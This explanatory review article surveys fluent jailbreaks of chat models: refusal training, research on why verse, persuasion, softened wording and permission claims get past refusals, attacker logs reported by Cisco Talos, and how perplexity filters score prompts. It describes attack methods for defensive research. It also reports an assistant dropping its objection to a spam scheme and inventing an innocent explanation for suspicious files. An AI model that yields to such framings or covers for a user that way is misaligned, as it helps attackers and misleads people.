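# Fluent jailbreak prompts: why safety-trained chat models answer them and why perplexity and keyword filters miss them

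## What is a fluent jailbreak?

A fluent jailbreak is a prompt that reads as coherent language and gets a chat model to give a harmful answer that its developers trained it to refuse. The best-known automated jailbreaks of 2023, by contrast, ended in strings of symbols and broken words. Perplexity filters block text to which a language model assigns low probability, and keyword filters block text containing listed words or patterns. Both take little compute, but they tend to miss fluent jailbreaks because the wording is ordinary.

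### How a chat model learns to refuse

A language model is first trained to predict the next token (a word, word piece or symbol) in a text. This does not by itself teach it to refuse requests, so developers add that training afterwards, usually in two stages.

The first is supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts with good answers and adjust the model to make the tokens of each answer more probable, given the prompt. Most of the examples show helpful replies, and a few pair a harmful prompt with a refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), drawing on work from 2023, reports that when these refusals make up about 5 per cent of the examples, the model often replies safely to about 95 per cent of toxic prompts.

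The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a grading model scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI changed what the grader rewards. OpenAI used to train its models to either comply or refuse, depending on the user's apparent intent. For GPT-5, it switched to a reward that multiplies a safety score by a helpfulness score, each between 0 and 1. A clearly unsafe answer gets zero however useful it is. A safe refusal that points to a legitimate alternative can still get some reward.

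Other safety-training methods exist, and none is clearly best. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared plain supervised fine-tuning, supervised fine-tuning that adds written reasoning to the safety decision, and preference optimisation, which trains on better and worse answers to the same prompt. They wanted refusal that does not depend on a few fragile components of the network, does not reduce general ability and responds to small corrective edits. Across three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters, no method achieved all three goals.

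Whatever the safety training method, the model learns a tendency to refuse harmful requests, not a rule that compares each request with a list of forbidden topics. This tendency can fail on wording unlike anything in the training examples.

### What counts as a jailbreak

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey), formally define a jailbreak. An attacker takes a harmful request that the model refuses and transforms it into a different prompt, which the model answers. A human or automated judge then decides whether the answer fulfils the *original* request. The judge uses the original because the transformed prompt may disguise what the attacker wanted.

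Under this definition, a model that answers a harmful request straight away has a gap in its training but has not been jailbroken. A strange prompt that gets a harmless answer is not a jailbreak either. Companies often use the word more broadly. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) applies it to any technique that bypasses a model's safeguards, including the separate filters around the model.

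Models have become harder to jailbreak. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra refuses 91.5 per cent of requests in the company's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still fails to refuse about one request in twelve, and Anthropic considers it probably impossible to make any model fully robust.

### Where a filter can sit

Since trained refusal leaks, developers add filters. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, another survey under that heading, sort them by position.

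A filter *before the model* receives only the prompt. It can block an attack before the model runs, but it has to infer from the prompt what the answer would be. Perplexity filters are of this type, and so are many guard models. Guard models are separate classifiers, often language models themselves, that label text as safe or unsafe.

A filter on the answer can check the harmful text itself, if there is any, but it adds delay because it must wait for the model to write. Keyword filters can check answers as well as prompts.

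A filter *inside the model* uses the numbers the network computes while processing the prompt. Customers who rent a closed model cannot build one because they do not have access to those numbers.

Large developers combine filters at different positions. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system in which a probe on the model's internal activations screens every exchange, using little compute. The probe passes suspicious exchanges to a second stage that uses more compute and judges the answer together with the prompt. Defenders can also alter the prompt before the model receives it, which *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) lists separately from filtering.

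### Garbled suffixes, fluent suffixes and semantic jailbreaks

A harmless stand-in shows the differences. Suppose a developer has trained a model to refuse to give out a recipe for lemonade.

A prompt with a **garbled suffix** asks for the recipe outright and then trails off into something like "plinth;} Tuesday((oro vex==". GCG, a method from 2023, produces suffixes of this type: an optimisation program picks the tokens for their effect on the model and pays no attention to whether they make sense. (The string here is invented and has no effect on anything.)

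A prompt with a **fluent suffix** also asks for the recipe outright, but the text after the request is readable, such as a sentence about the weather in the village where the lemons grow. A program or a specially trained model has again chosen the words for their effect on the chat model, though they look like a digression to a human reader.

A **semantic jailbreak** may not contain a direct request for the recipe. The prompt might instead ask for a chapter of a novel about a family with a lemonade stall, in which the recipe would come up along the way. The fictional framing leads the model to supply it. Fiction is one of many possible framings. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) sorts jailbreaks into seven families by mechanism, with impersonation and fictional scenarios in one and persuasion in another.

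The sharpest definition of the semantic kind comes from an audit of defences published in August 2026. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, call a jailbreak semantic when it meets two conditions:

1. It is fluent natural language, with perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model) in the range of ordinary text.
2. It has no compact stretch of tokens whose removal would disarm it, because the harmful content is what the prompt as a whole means.

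The two conditions also separate the other kinds. A garbled suffix fails both. A fluent suffix meets the perplexity condition but fails the removal condition, because without the sentence about the weather, the prompt is a plain request that the model refuses. A defender can therefore look for the point where the suffix begins. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, record the token at which each suffix in their test set begins, so they can check whether a detector locates the suffix as well as flagging the prompt. A semantic jailbreak has no such starting point. A prompt written entirely in cipher would have none either, but it would fail the perplexity condition, so the definition needs both.

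Perplexity is much easier to check than the second condition because it takes one calculation. Showing that a prompt has no compact stretch whose removal stops the jailbreak from working would require deleting each candidate stretch and rerunning the model every time. The prompts in the audit average about 400 tokens, and a text of that length contains about 80,000 unbroken stretches. Pratap and colleagues deleted text only from the end of each prompt, at three depths, so for most of their corpus the support for the second condition comes from how such prompts work in general.

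### Sources disagree about which attacks are fluent

The audit groups three automated methods, GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR, as "token-level" attacks with anomalous statistics. AutoDAN evolves candidate prompts with a genetic algorithm, and PAIR uses one language model to write and revise prompts aimed at another.

Other authors divide these attacks differently. Xu and colleagues classify GCG as token-level, PAIR as prompt-level and AutoDAN as both. *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) counts prompts written by language-model agents as prompt-level attacks, which it describes as typically more natural. Wang and colleagues call AutoDAN's output human-readable.

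In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) built a filter that scores how rare each pair of neighbouring tokens is in a large body of text. It stopped almost all unmodified GCG prompts but had little effect on prompts from PAIR, AutoDAN and BEAST, three methods that aim to produce readable text.

The audit's grouping looks wrong, at least for PAIR, which rewrites the whole request and leaves no suffix to cut off. The audit cites only one perplexity figure for the group (nearly 90 per cent of strings score above 1,000), and that figure comes from GCG alone.

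This difference matters when comparing results. Published results show that Semantic Smoothing, a defence that paraphrases prompts, holds up against GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN. None of these attacks is fluent under the audit's grouping, but PAIR and AutoDAN are under the more common one, which somewhat weakens the audit's complaint that defences have mostly faced statistically odd attacks.

The names can also be confusing, because two unrelated methods are called AutoDAN, one by Zhu and colleagues and one by Liu and colleagues. Alshaalan and Rodrigues use both and rename the second AutoDAN-HGA. They treat its output as a suffix, whereas Boreiko and colleagues place the generated text in front of the request. Alshaalan and Rodrigues's test set contains 1,012 attacks, of which 200 are GCG prompts and 812 come from methods they present as fluent. Pooled results therefore have to be broken down by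 attack type to show how well a detector handles fluent jailbreaks. A detector that caught every GCG prompt and nothing else would score about 20 per cent on the whole set and zero on the fluent part.

### How researchers score attacks and detectors

**Attack success rate** is the share of attempts that a judge counts as having drawn a harmful answer. It describes the whole system, model and filters together. The other common measures describe the detector alone, and a small invented example is enough to define them. Suppose 100 attacks and 1,000 harmless prompts pass through a detector:

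| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless prompts | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

- **Recall** is the share of attacks that the detector flags: 80 of 100, or 80 per cent.
- The **false-positive rate** is the share of harmless prompts that it flags: 50 of 1,000, or 5 per cent.
- **Precision** is the share of alarms that are correct: 80 of 130, or about 62 per cent.
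- **F1** is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). Here it comes to about 0.70.

The model may still refuse an attack that the detector misses. If the detector lets through 20 of 100 attacks and the model refuses 15 of those, 5 succeed, and the attack success rate is 5 per cent.

Precision and F1 depend heavily on how common attacks are. If the number of harmless prompts rises to 100,000 while the 100 attacks and the detector stay the same, recall and the false-positive rate don't change, but false alarms rise to 5,000, precision drops to 1.6 per cent and F1 drops to 0.03. The test set of Alshaalan and Rodrigues contains as many harmless prompts as attacks, which is convenient for comparing detectors but unlike the traffic of any ordinary chat service. The system of Cunningham and colleagues gives some indication of what a large service can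 tolerate. It flagged 0.05 per cent of production traffic, while its predecessor flagged 0.38 per cent, a rate that Cunningham and colleagues say had limited its use.

Most detectors give each prompt a score and raise an alarm when it exceeds a chosen threshold. **AUROC** measures how well the scores separate attacks from harmless prompts without requiring a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly picked attack scores higher than a randomly picked harmless prompt, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. If two attacks score 3 and 8 and two harmless prompts score 1 and 5, the attack scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A detector with a good AUROC can still catch few attacks at any false-positive rate low enough for practical use.

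Differences in how papers measure recall and success rates also make results harder to compare. Recall depends on what counts as an attack. For one defence, Pratap and colleagues compute it over the conversations in which the jailbreak succeeded, while Alshaalan and Rodrigues count every prompt that carries an attack suffix. Success rates depend on the judge. Boreiko and colleagues labelled 2,000 model answers by hand and compared several automated judges with those labels. The judge they adopted missed 18 per cent of the jailbreaks that the human labellers had found, and an early version of the guard model Llama Guard missed 52 per cent. The same attack could therefore look far weaker under a different judge. Even so, 20 of the 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys that Xu and colleagues reviewed assessed attacks by success rate alone.

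### Attackers who know the defence

An **adaptive attacker** knows which defence is in place and shapes the prompt to get past it. Boreiko and colleagues tested GCG on ten open models from 2023 and 2024. With no filter, it succeeded in 28 per cent of attempts on average. A filter lenient enough to pass 99.9 per cent of natural text cut the success rate of unmodified GCG prompts to almost zero. When they adapted GCG to the filter, its success rate rose again to 24 per cent.

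The August 2026 audit took its prompts mainly from public sources, and none had been tuned against the defences being tested. Pratap and colleagues chose such prompts deliberately, arguing that being built for cleverer opponents does not excuse a defence that fails against off-the-shelf prompts. Failure against an attacker who knows nothing about the defence is strong evidence of weakness, but success does not show how the defence would perform once the attacker learned about it.

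## Why does a safety-trained model answer a harmful request written in ordinary language?

Nobody has a complete answer. Researchers have proposed several explanations, which are largely compatible because they concern different things: what training rewarded, which kinds of text it covered, how the model represents a harmful request, and when in the answer refusal takes effect. The evidence is uneven, and some of the best-known experiments used encoded text or forced the first words of the answer, so it isn't obvious how their results apply to fluent jailbreaks.

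### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

Most later work starts from *Jailbroken* by Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), which proposed two ways in which safety training fails.

The first reason is **competing objectives**. Developers train a chat model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and avoid harm. These goals are usually compatible, but a prompt can make them conflict. For instance, it might combine a harmful request with harmless-looking instructions about the form of the answer that leave little room for a refusal.

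Wei and colleagues tried 30 types of prompt on 32 harmful requests and labelled the answers by hand. They also ran altered versions of the prompts to check that the instructions mattered. GPT-4 answered 22 per cent of the requests when the prompt dictated an enthusiastic opening, and 6 per cent when it dictated a neutral greeting. It answered 25 per cent when the prompt's rules excluded the usual phrases of refusal, and none when those rules were reversed. These differences amount to only five and eight answers out of 32, but both are in the direction the explanation predicts.

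The second is **mismatched generalisation**. A model learns language from an enormous and varied body of text, but safety training uses far less, so the model can handle some inputs that are unlike any it learned to refuse. The clearest demonstration used Base64, which encodes text as strings of letters and digits. GPT-4 answered 34 per cent of the encoded requests. Its greater ability made it more vulnerable than GPT-3.5 Turbo, which answered 3 per cent, mostly because it could not read them.

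Base64 looks nothing like fluent language, so applying the idea to fluent jailbreaks requires assuming that fiction, verse or roundabout phrasing can also fall outside what safety training covered. That assumption was a guess in 2023, but the experiments on wording described below have since made it much more plausible.

Wei and colleagues could not inspect how OpenAI and Anthropic had trained their models, and acknowledged that the confirmation of their two explanations was indirect. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called these explanations a prominent hypothesis and said the reasons for failure were not understood well enough.

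In fluent prompts, competing objectives are hard to tell apart from gaps in the safety training data. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) lists educational and research framings under competing objectives because they appeal to the model's training to be helpful. But such a framing might equally succeed because the safety examples contained few harmful requests from self-described teachers.

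### Refusal often depends on the first few words of the answer

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, studied the models' answers rather than the prompts. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96 per cent of its answers to 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and a Gemma chat model's openings were just as uniform. They suspected that safety training had mainly taught the models to produce these openings.

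Researchers tested this by forcing base models, which had no safety training, to begin their answers with a refusal. Without this opening, the Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6 per cent of the instructions. When its answer had to start with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure fell to 2.1 per cent. For the Gemma base model, it fell from 85.4 to 1.0 per cent. Base models already continue a refusal once it has begun, so safety training can get most of its effect by changing the first few tokens of an answer.

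Two further measurements suggest that training took this shortcut. Qi and colleagues compared each chat model's token-by-token predictions with its base model's over prepared harmful answers. The predictions differed most in the first few tokens and much less afterwards. The researchers then started the chat models' answers with the opening tokens of those harmful answers, and the share of harmful completions rose from near zero to over 50 per cent as they supplied more tokens.

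The training methods help explain the shortcut. People who write example answers have little reason to write one that starts helping and then stops. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal never writes the harmful continuation that the grader would penalize.

This only partly explains why fluent jailbreaks work. In the lemonade novel example, once the model has written "Chapter One", its safety training does little to stop it before it reaches the recipe. But the experiments forced the model's opening words, so they do not show why a fluent prompt leads the model to write them itself. The experiments also used only small models from two families, which are now more than two years old.

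Newer work shows that developers can train refusal to extend further into an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard preference optimisation with a staged order of training on three models. Summed over the answer, the staged order suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly. It also raised average suppression between tokens 20 and 100 from 3.3 to 9.0, so the effect lasted well past the opening.

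A model may also have usable information that its answer is harmful long after it has started to comply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) examined activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text, at various points in harmful answers. The further an answer had gone, the more clearly the activations distinguished it from a harmless one. This signal was strong when the researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn and measured the activations there, but much weaker at the answer's ordinary tokens.

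### Representing harm and deciding to refuse

A model may have the information that a request is harmful and still answer it, possibly because judging a request harmful and refusing it are separate processes inside the network.

Researchers study this with *directions*. To find a direction, they average a model's activations over many harmful prompts and subtract the average over harmless ones. They score a new prompt's harmfulness by how far its activations lie along this direction. They can also add the direction to the activations while the model runs, which they call steering, and see how its behaviour changes.

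Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, measured activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes the formatting after the instruction. Activations at the end of the instruction grouped by whether the request was harmful, even when the model went on to answer it. Activations at the end of the prompt grouped by whether the model was going to refuse. For jailbreak prompts, the refusal measurement was low overall, but the harmfulness measurement stayed high for some types of jailbreak.

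Readings only show correlation, so Zhao and colleagues also steered the model. After each harmless instruction, they added a question asking whether the request could cause harm. Steering towards harmfulness changed the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering towards refusal mostly left it at "No". They took the second result as a sign that the model's judgement had not changed.

The second result is weaker than it looks. A commenter on the LessWrong summary of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* asked what "refusal" meant in this test, and the researchers replied that they had counted "No" as the refusal. They added that the refusal direction may just bring out refusing words. If so, steering towards refusal would favour "No" whether or not the model's underlying judgement had changed. Steering towards harmfulness does not have this problem, so it is better evidence.

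Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, took the same kind of readings for three attacks on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. A persona prompt left the harm reading high and lowered the refusal reading. Prompts from PAIR, which rewrites the request in natural language, did the reverse. An attack that disguises the request as computer code lowered both.

The PAIR jailbreaks succeeded even though the refusal reading was up, which is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the theory. Either the direction captures only part of what decides a refusal, or a high refusal reading has little effect unless the harm reading is also high.

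Chua and colleagues also measured both signals over the first 32 tokens of the answer. For the persona and PAIR prompts, both were strong again, but by then the model had started to comply. This fits Qi and colleagues' finding that safety training has little effect after the opening of an answer.

Amplifying the harm signal can restore refusal, but it can also make a model refuse harmless prompts. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) tested this on a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, under an attack that supplies the start of the answer. Amplifying the signal during the answer restored refusal for 71 to 83 per cent of harmful prompts at best, and at those settings the model also refused 40 to 50 per cent of harmless ones.

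### Softer wording changes the harm reading itself

An experiment shows that a model often fails to register the harm in a fluent jailbreak. Earlier work by Zhao and colleagues could suggest instead that the model usually registers the harm but doesn't act on it.

Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, took 647 harmful requests from public test sets and prepared three versions of each, differing only in how openly they stated the aim. In the lemonade example, the blunt version is a demand for the forbidden recipe, and the indirect version is a question about how a person might make such a drink. Two language models checked that the intent stayed the same, and human annotators confirmed it. Karne then drew eight answers to each version from Gemma-4-31B, an open model released in 2026, and counted a request as answered if at least one of the eight complied.

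The model answered 12 of the 647 blunt requests, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones. None of these prompts contained a persona, story or argument.

Karne had the answers graded against the original request, to check whether the indirect requests were simply milder ones that the model was right to answer. Of the 344 requests that the model refused in blunt form and answered in a softer one, 297 drew at least one answer that both automated graders rated harmful, which rules out that explanation for most of them. The eight attempts make the model look more compliant than a single attempt would, but they do so at every level of bluntness.

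The model's internal harm reading fell as the wording became softer. Karne measured this reading in standard deviations of the readings for harmless prompts. Across the 344 requests, it was on average 3.8 standard deviations lower for the softer form that the model answered than for the blunt form. At every level of bluntness, the requests that the model answered had much lower readings than those it refused.

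Fluent jailbreaks can work in at least two ways. Some framings, such as the personas Chua and colleagues tested, leave the model's harm signal intact, but the model still doesn't refuse. Softened wording weakens the signal, so detectors built on the model's activations are more likely to miss those prompts.

An older study, however, suggests that the harm reading does not fully explain why jailbreaks succeed. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) found that successful jailbreaks lowered the reading in most of the models tested, but the prompts that lowered it most, poems and distracting extra requests, did not have the highest success rates. Karne's internal readings also come from a single target model, and all the prompts were single messages in English.

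### Verse

A harmful request written as verse has an unusual form but is still readable. Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, tested such requests on 25 models from nine providers. They wrote 20 poems by hand, in English and Italian, each ending in an explicit instruction. On average, the models gave unsafe answers to 62 per cent of the poems.

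The second experiment is more informative, because the twenty hand-picked poems might have succeeded through skilful writing. Bisconti and colleagues had a language model turn 1,200 harmful prompts from a standard safety benchmark into verse, using the same instructions for each. The tested models gave unsafe answers to 8 per cent of the prose versions and 43 per cent of the verse versions. Three language models judged the answers by majority vote, and human annotators checked a sample.

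The differences between providers are hard to reconcile with the title's claim that the mechanism is universal. The rate rose from 10 to 72 per cent for DeepSeek's models and from 9 to 66 per cent for Google's, but only from 2 to 9 per cent for OpenAI's and from 2 to 5 per cent for Anthropic's.

The experiment also does not show which features of verse make it work. The poems used metaphor, imagery and narrative as well as rhythm, and Bisconti and colleagues did not test these separately. Karne's results suggest that indirectness may explain much of the effect, because poems seldom make blunt requests. Rewriting the same prompts as equally figurative prose would have helped settle this.

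Mismatched generalisation is still the natural explanation. The models can interpret verse, but many refuse the same request much less often when it is written as a poem.

### Persuasion

The best evidence on persuasion comes from *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), which tested the persuasion principles of the psychologist Robert Cialdini, one of its co-authors. The researchers asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all set to reason before answering, for help in making regulated substances. For each principle, they wrote a persuasive prompt and a control of similar length, tone and context that left the principle out. They ran every combination of model, substance, principle and prompt version 500 times, for a total of 126,000 conversations.

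Compliance rose from 35.3 per cent with the controls to 51.3 per cent with the persuasive prompts. It rose for all 21 pairings of model and principle, and the increase was statistically significant for 19.

| Principle | Control | Persuasive version |
|---|---|---|
| Authority (an expert asks) | 25% | 35% |
| Commitment (the model has already met a smaller request) | 47% | 83% |
| Liking (praise) | 19% | 26% |
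| Reciprocity (a favour comes first) | 24% | 31% |
| Scarcity (time is short) | 54% | 63% |
| Social proof (others do it) | 57% | 76% |
| Unity (a shared identity) | 23% | 45% |

Compliance with the control prompts ranges from 19 to 57 per cent, although none of them contains persuasion and all concern the same substances and models. That spread is wider than the effect of any single principle. In the published example, the control for commitment is the bare question, and compliance with it is 47 per cent, higher than for the persuasive versions of authority, liking, reciprocity and unity. The experiment shows that adding a principle to a given prompt raises compliance, but not that a persuasive prompt works better than just asking. Meincke and colleagues warn against reading the results as a ranking of principles, since much depends on how each prompt words the principle.

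The researchers chose substances for which the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied, because a change would be easiest to see there. The percentages therefore don't measure how often models help with dangerous requests in general, and they provide little evidence about requests that models refuse almost every time.

*Call Me A Jerk* (2025), the group's preliminary study, found a much larger effect on GPT-4o mini, with compliance rising from about 33 to 72 per cent. GPT-4o mini was an older model without a reasoning step, and part of the study tested a milder request, to insult the user. The reasoning models sometimes identified the tactic in their written reasoning, but the effect did not disappear.

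Meincke and colleagues tentatively suggest that models learn to defer to experts and keep to what they have begun because human writing is full of people who do so. Raters then strengthen these patterns by rewarding polite and cooperative answers. This second step is a specific form of competing objectives, because the training that makes a model pleasant to deal with also makes it easier to persuade. The experiment did not vary the training, so the explanation remains a conjecture.

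### What attackers actually type

Laboratory prompts may differ from those that criminals use. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* (2026) offers a rare look at criminals' prompts. Talos, the threat-research group of the network company Cisco, collected prompt logs and related files that AI tools, including Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini, had left on attackers' machines. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), the hackers had accidentally exposed this material online.

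Cisco Talos found that attackers usually claimed to have permission. It found no sophisticated encoding. Some attackers said they owned the equipment, and others described the work as a security competition or part of a bug bounty, in which companies pay outsiders to find flaws. Several saved an authorisation in the tool's memory so that they didn't have to repeat it. One group used neutral verbs in its instructions, which is close to the softening that Karne tested. Some also split the work across sessions.

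In one case, a man running a bulk-mail operation asked an assistant about the legality of his plan. The assistant objected that the recipients had never signed up and called the scheme close to phishing. When he replied that they were former users of his own site, the assistant dropped the objection and made up an innocent explanation for file names that suggested otherwise.

Some other models would not test a company's systems without written authorisation, and one refused to run an exploit against a live website. One model began to object to an attack tool only after it had built the basic version. Another attacker switched to a model without safety training after getting refusals.

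These case studies cannot show how common any technique is. Talos gives no count of requests, refusals or successes. The logs come from people careless enough to leave them exposed, who may also be less likely to use elaborate methods. In some cases, Talos could not tell whether the user was a criminal or a legitimate tester. Still, the logs show that plain claims were enough for a number of real attackers using current tools.

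Unlike a poem, a claim of permission may make a request legitimate if it is true. The model cannot check the claim, even by reading the request more carefully, because the deciding fact lies outside the text. A developer can have the model refuse all such requests, but then it fails to help people who defend computer systems. Cisco Talos' *The story behind the intelligence* (2026) calls this a "safety penalty" and gives an example from July 2026, when the main cloud model used by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, refused to analyse forensic data during a breach. The developer therefore has to trade helpfulness against safety, and better training can only shift the balance.

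### Why do some models refuse nearly all of these prompts?

The explanations so far account for why models fail, but they should also account for why some models hardly fail. In the verse experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave unsafe answers to 0.6 per cent of the prompts converted to verse, a lower rate than for the prose originals. Pratap and colleagues found with their public prompts that, for a given type of attack, the choice of model mattered more than the choice of defence around it.

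Some of this robustness could be measurement error. *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026) checked automated graders against reference labels. In one set of answers to fictional framings, two small graders recognised none of the 26 answers that the reference labels counted as compliance, while a better grader recognised all of them. Three decisions about how to treat the labels moved the share of prompts that Claude Opus 5 did not refuse from 42.3 to 58.7 per cent. Neither figure is an attack success rate, because a non-refusal need not be harmful. But Bisconti and colleagues used the same judges for every provider, and grading errors are unlikely to produce a gap as wide as 5 to 72 per cent.

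Another possibility is that the robust models did not understand the poems. Bisconti and colleagues suggested this as one reason smaller models sometimes refused more often. It cannot be ruled out from their scores, because they counted an answer as safe if it treated the poem as literature. But smaller models were not consistently safer. GPT-5 nano gave fewer unsafe answers than GPT-5, while the smaller of OpenAI's open models gave more than the larger one, 23 per cent against 9. Poor comprehension is also unlikely to explain why Claude Opus 4.1, a large model, gave unsafe answers only about 5 per cent of the time.

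The competing-objectives explanation predicts that every model trained to be both helpful and safe will have some weakness. It can predict which models will be weak only if developers balance the two goals differently, which they probably do. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a reward that multiplies the helpfulness and safety scores, which leaves less to gain from trading safety for helpfulness. GPT-5 did well on the verse prompts, with 6 per cent unsafe answers, but it differs from the weaker models in too many other ways to attribute this result to the reward.

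Mismatched generalisation more specifically predicts that a model should refuse familiar framings but remain vulnerable to unfamiliar ones, because a developer can collect the prompts that circulate in public and train on them. Claude v1.3 behaved this way in 2023. It refused every role-play prompt that Wei and colleagues tried, including popular ones that worked on GPT-4, and they saw signs that Anthropic had trained it to do so. Yet for each of the 32 requests, some other type of prompt succeeded. The model also refused a harmless request placed inside the same role-play prompts, which showed that the training had overshot.

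On this account, a model's refusal of public prompts is weak evidence that it will refuse new ones. The verse results are more encouraging, because verse was a fairly unusual attack when Bisconti and colleagues ran their tests. Unless Anthropic and OpenAI had already trained on harmful requests in verse, which outsiders cannot check, their models had learned something that carries over between styles. Outsiders also cannot tell how much of a closed model's refusal comes from training and how much from the provider's separate filters.

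If shallow refusal explains these failures, models with deeper safety training should recover more often after starting a harmful answer. Nobody has yet compared the depth of safety training across the large commercial models, so we don't know whether it helps explain why some of them are more resistant.

The account based on separate representations has been tested most directly. Chua and colleagues fine-tuned models so that the harm and refusal signals rise together on harmful input, both in the prompt and in the first part of the answer. The average success rate across four types of jailbreak fell by a factor of 4.67 on Llama-3.1-8B and 4.75 on Qwen-2.5-7B, and the models did not refuse more harmless requests. Each comparison used the same model before and after fine-tuning, so differences between companies can't explain the drop. But the fine-tuning also trained the models directly to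 refuse harmful requests, which may explain some of it.

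## How do perplexity filters work, and what do they catch?

A perplexity filter measures how predictable a prompt is to a language model and blocks it if it is too unpredictable. The calculation takes no account of what the prompt asks for, so the filter can catch an attack only if the attack's wording is less predictable than that of ordinary prompts. This was true of the garbled suffixes that led researchers to try perplexity filters in 2023.

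### Calculating perplexity

The filter runs the prompt through a *reference model*, which gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. If a prompt has *t* tokens and *p*ᵢ is the probability of token number *i*, then

perplexity = exp[ −(1/*t*) × (log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₜ) ]

If a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 to the four tokens of a text, the negative logarithms of those probabilities are 0.693, 1.386, 0.693 and 1.386, which average 1.040. The text's perplexity is exp(1.040), or about 2.83. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 2.83 equally likely tokens at each step. A text the model predicted with certainty would have a perplexity of 1, and there is no upper limit.

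Adding a fifth token with a probability of 0.0001 raises perplexity from 2.83 to 14.5. If the same token came at the end of a 400-token text that was otherwise equally predictable, perplexity would only rise from 2.83 to 2.89. So a perplexity filter can flag a short harmless prompt because of one odd word and miss a stretch of nonsense in a long prompt.

Garbled suffixes have high perplexity because hardly any of their tokens are likely given the text before them. The suffixes in the 2023 studies were about 20 tokens long and followed short requests, so they made up much of the text over which the filter averaged.

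A suffix can look odd and still have low perplexity. GCG starts its search from a row of 20 exclamation marks, and prompts that still end in this row have a perplexity below 18, because each exclamation mark after the first few is easy to predict.

### Choosing a reference model and a threshold

The reference model can be the chat model that the filter protects or a small, old model such as OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019. A score is hard to interpret unless you know which model produced it, because models split text into different tokens and give them different probabilities. This is one reason Boreiko and colleagues built their filter on counts of neighbouring tokens, which give a prompt the same score whichever chat model is under attack.

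The reference model's training data matters too. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026), which uses perplexity to detect machine-written text, found that GPT-2 did worse on multilingual text than GPT-Neo, which was trained more broadly. It attributes this to GPT-2's focus on English, which makes its probabilities for other languages less stable.

Developers have set the threshold in several ways. Some use the highest perplexity in a set of plainly worded harmful requests, so the filter passes all of those requests and leaves the model to refuse them. Others choose a false-positive rate, such as 1 per cent, and find the threshold that produces it on harmless text. Still others pick the threshold that gives the best score on a labelled set of attacks and harmless prompts.

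### The founding study

Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, scored three groups of prompts with GPT-2:

- 1,407 machine-made prompts, which they produced by running GCG against the open model Vicuna-7B on 67 harmful requests. This took 50 hours on one high-end GPU.
- 79 jailbreaks written by people, from a public collection of prompts said to work on GPT-4.
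- 174,923 harmless prompts from seven sources, including conversations with GPT-4, reading-comprehension questions, scientific problems and requests about Python code.

They labelled prompts by intent, so an attack counted as an attack whether or not it would have worked on any particular model.

Nearly 90 per cent of the GCG prompts had a perplexity above 1,000. Excluding those that still ended in exclamation marks, all were above 200. The human-written jailbreaks had about the same perplexity as ordinary text.

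Most harmless prompts in proper English had low perplexity, but some harmless prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks. These were often single words or short phrases from the middle of a conversation, especially if they contained code, mathematics, misspellings, unusual symbols or words from other languages. Perplexity could not be calculated for some one-word messages, such as "Yes" and "continue", because a lone token has no earlier tokens to predict it from.

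*Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives an example of how easily short text can get a high perplexity score. Under GPT-2, "This film is good" has a perplexity of 137 and "This film is bad" has 237. Misspelling "good" as "goodd" raises the first sentence's perplexity to 1,045, which is higher than that of some of the GCG prompts.

### Adding length to perplexity

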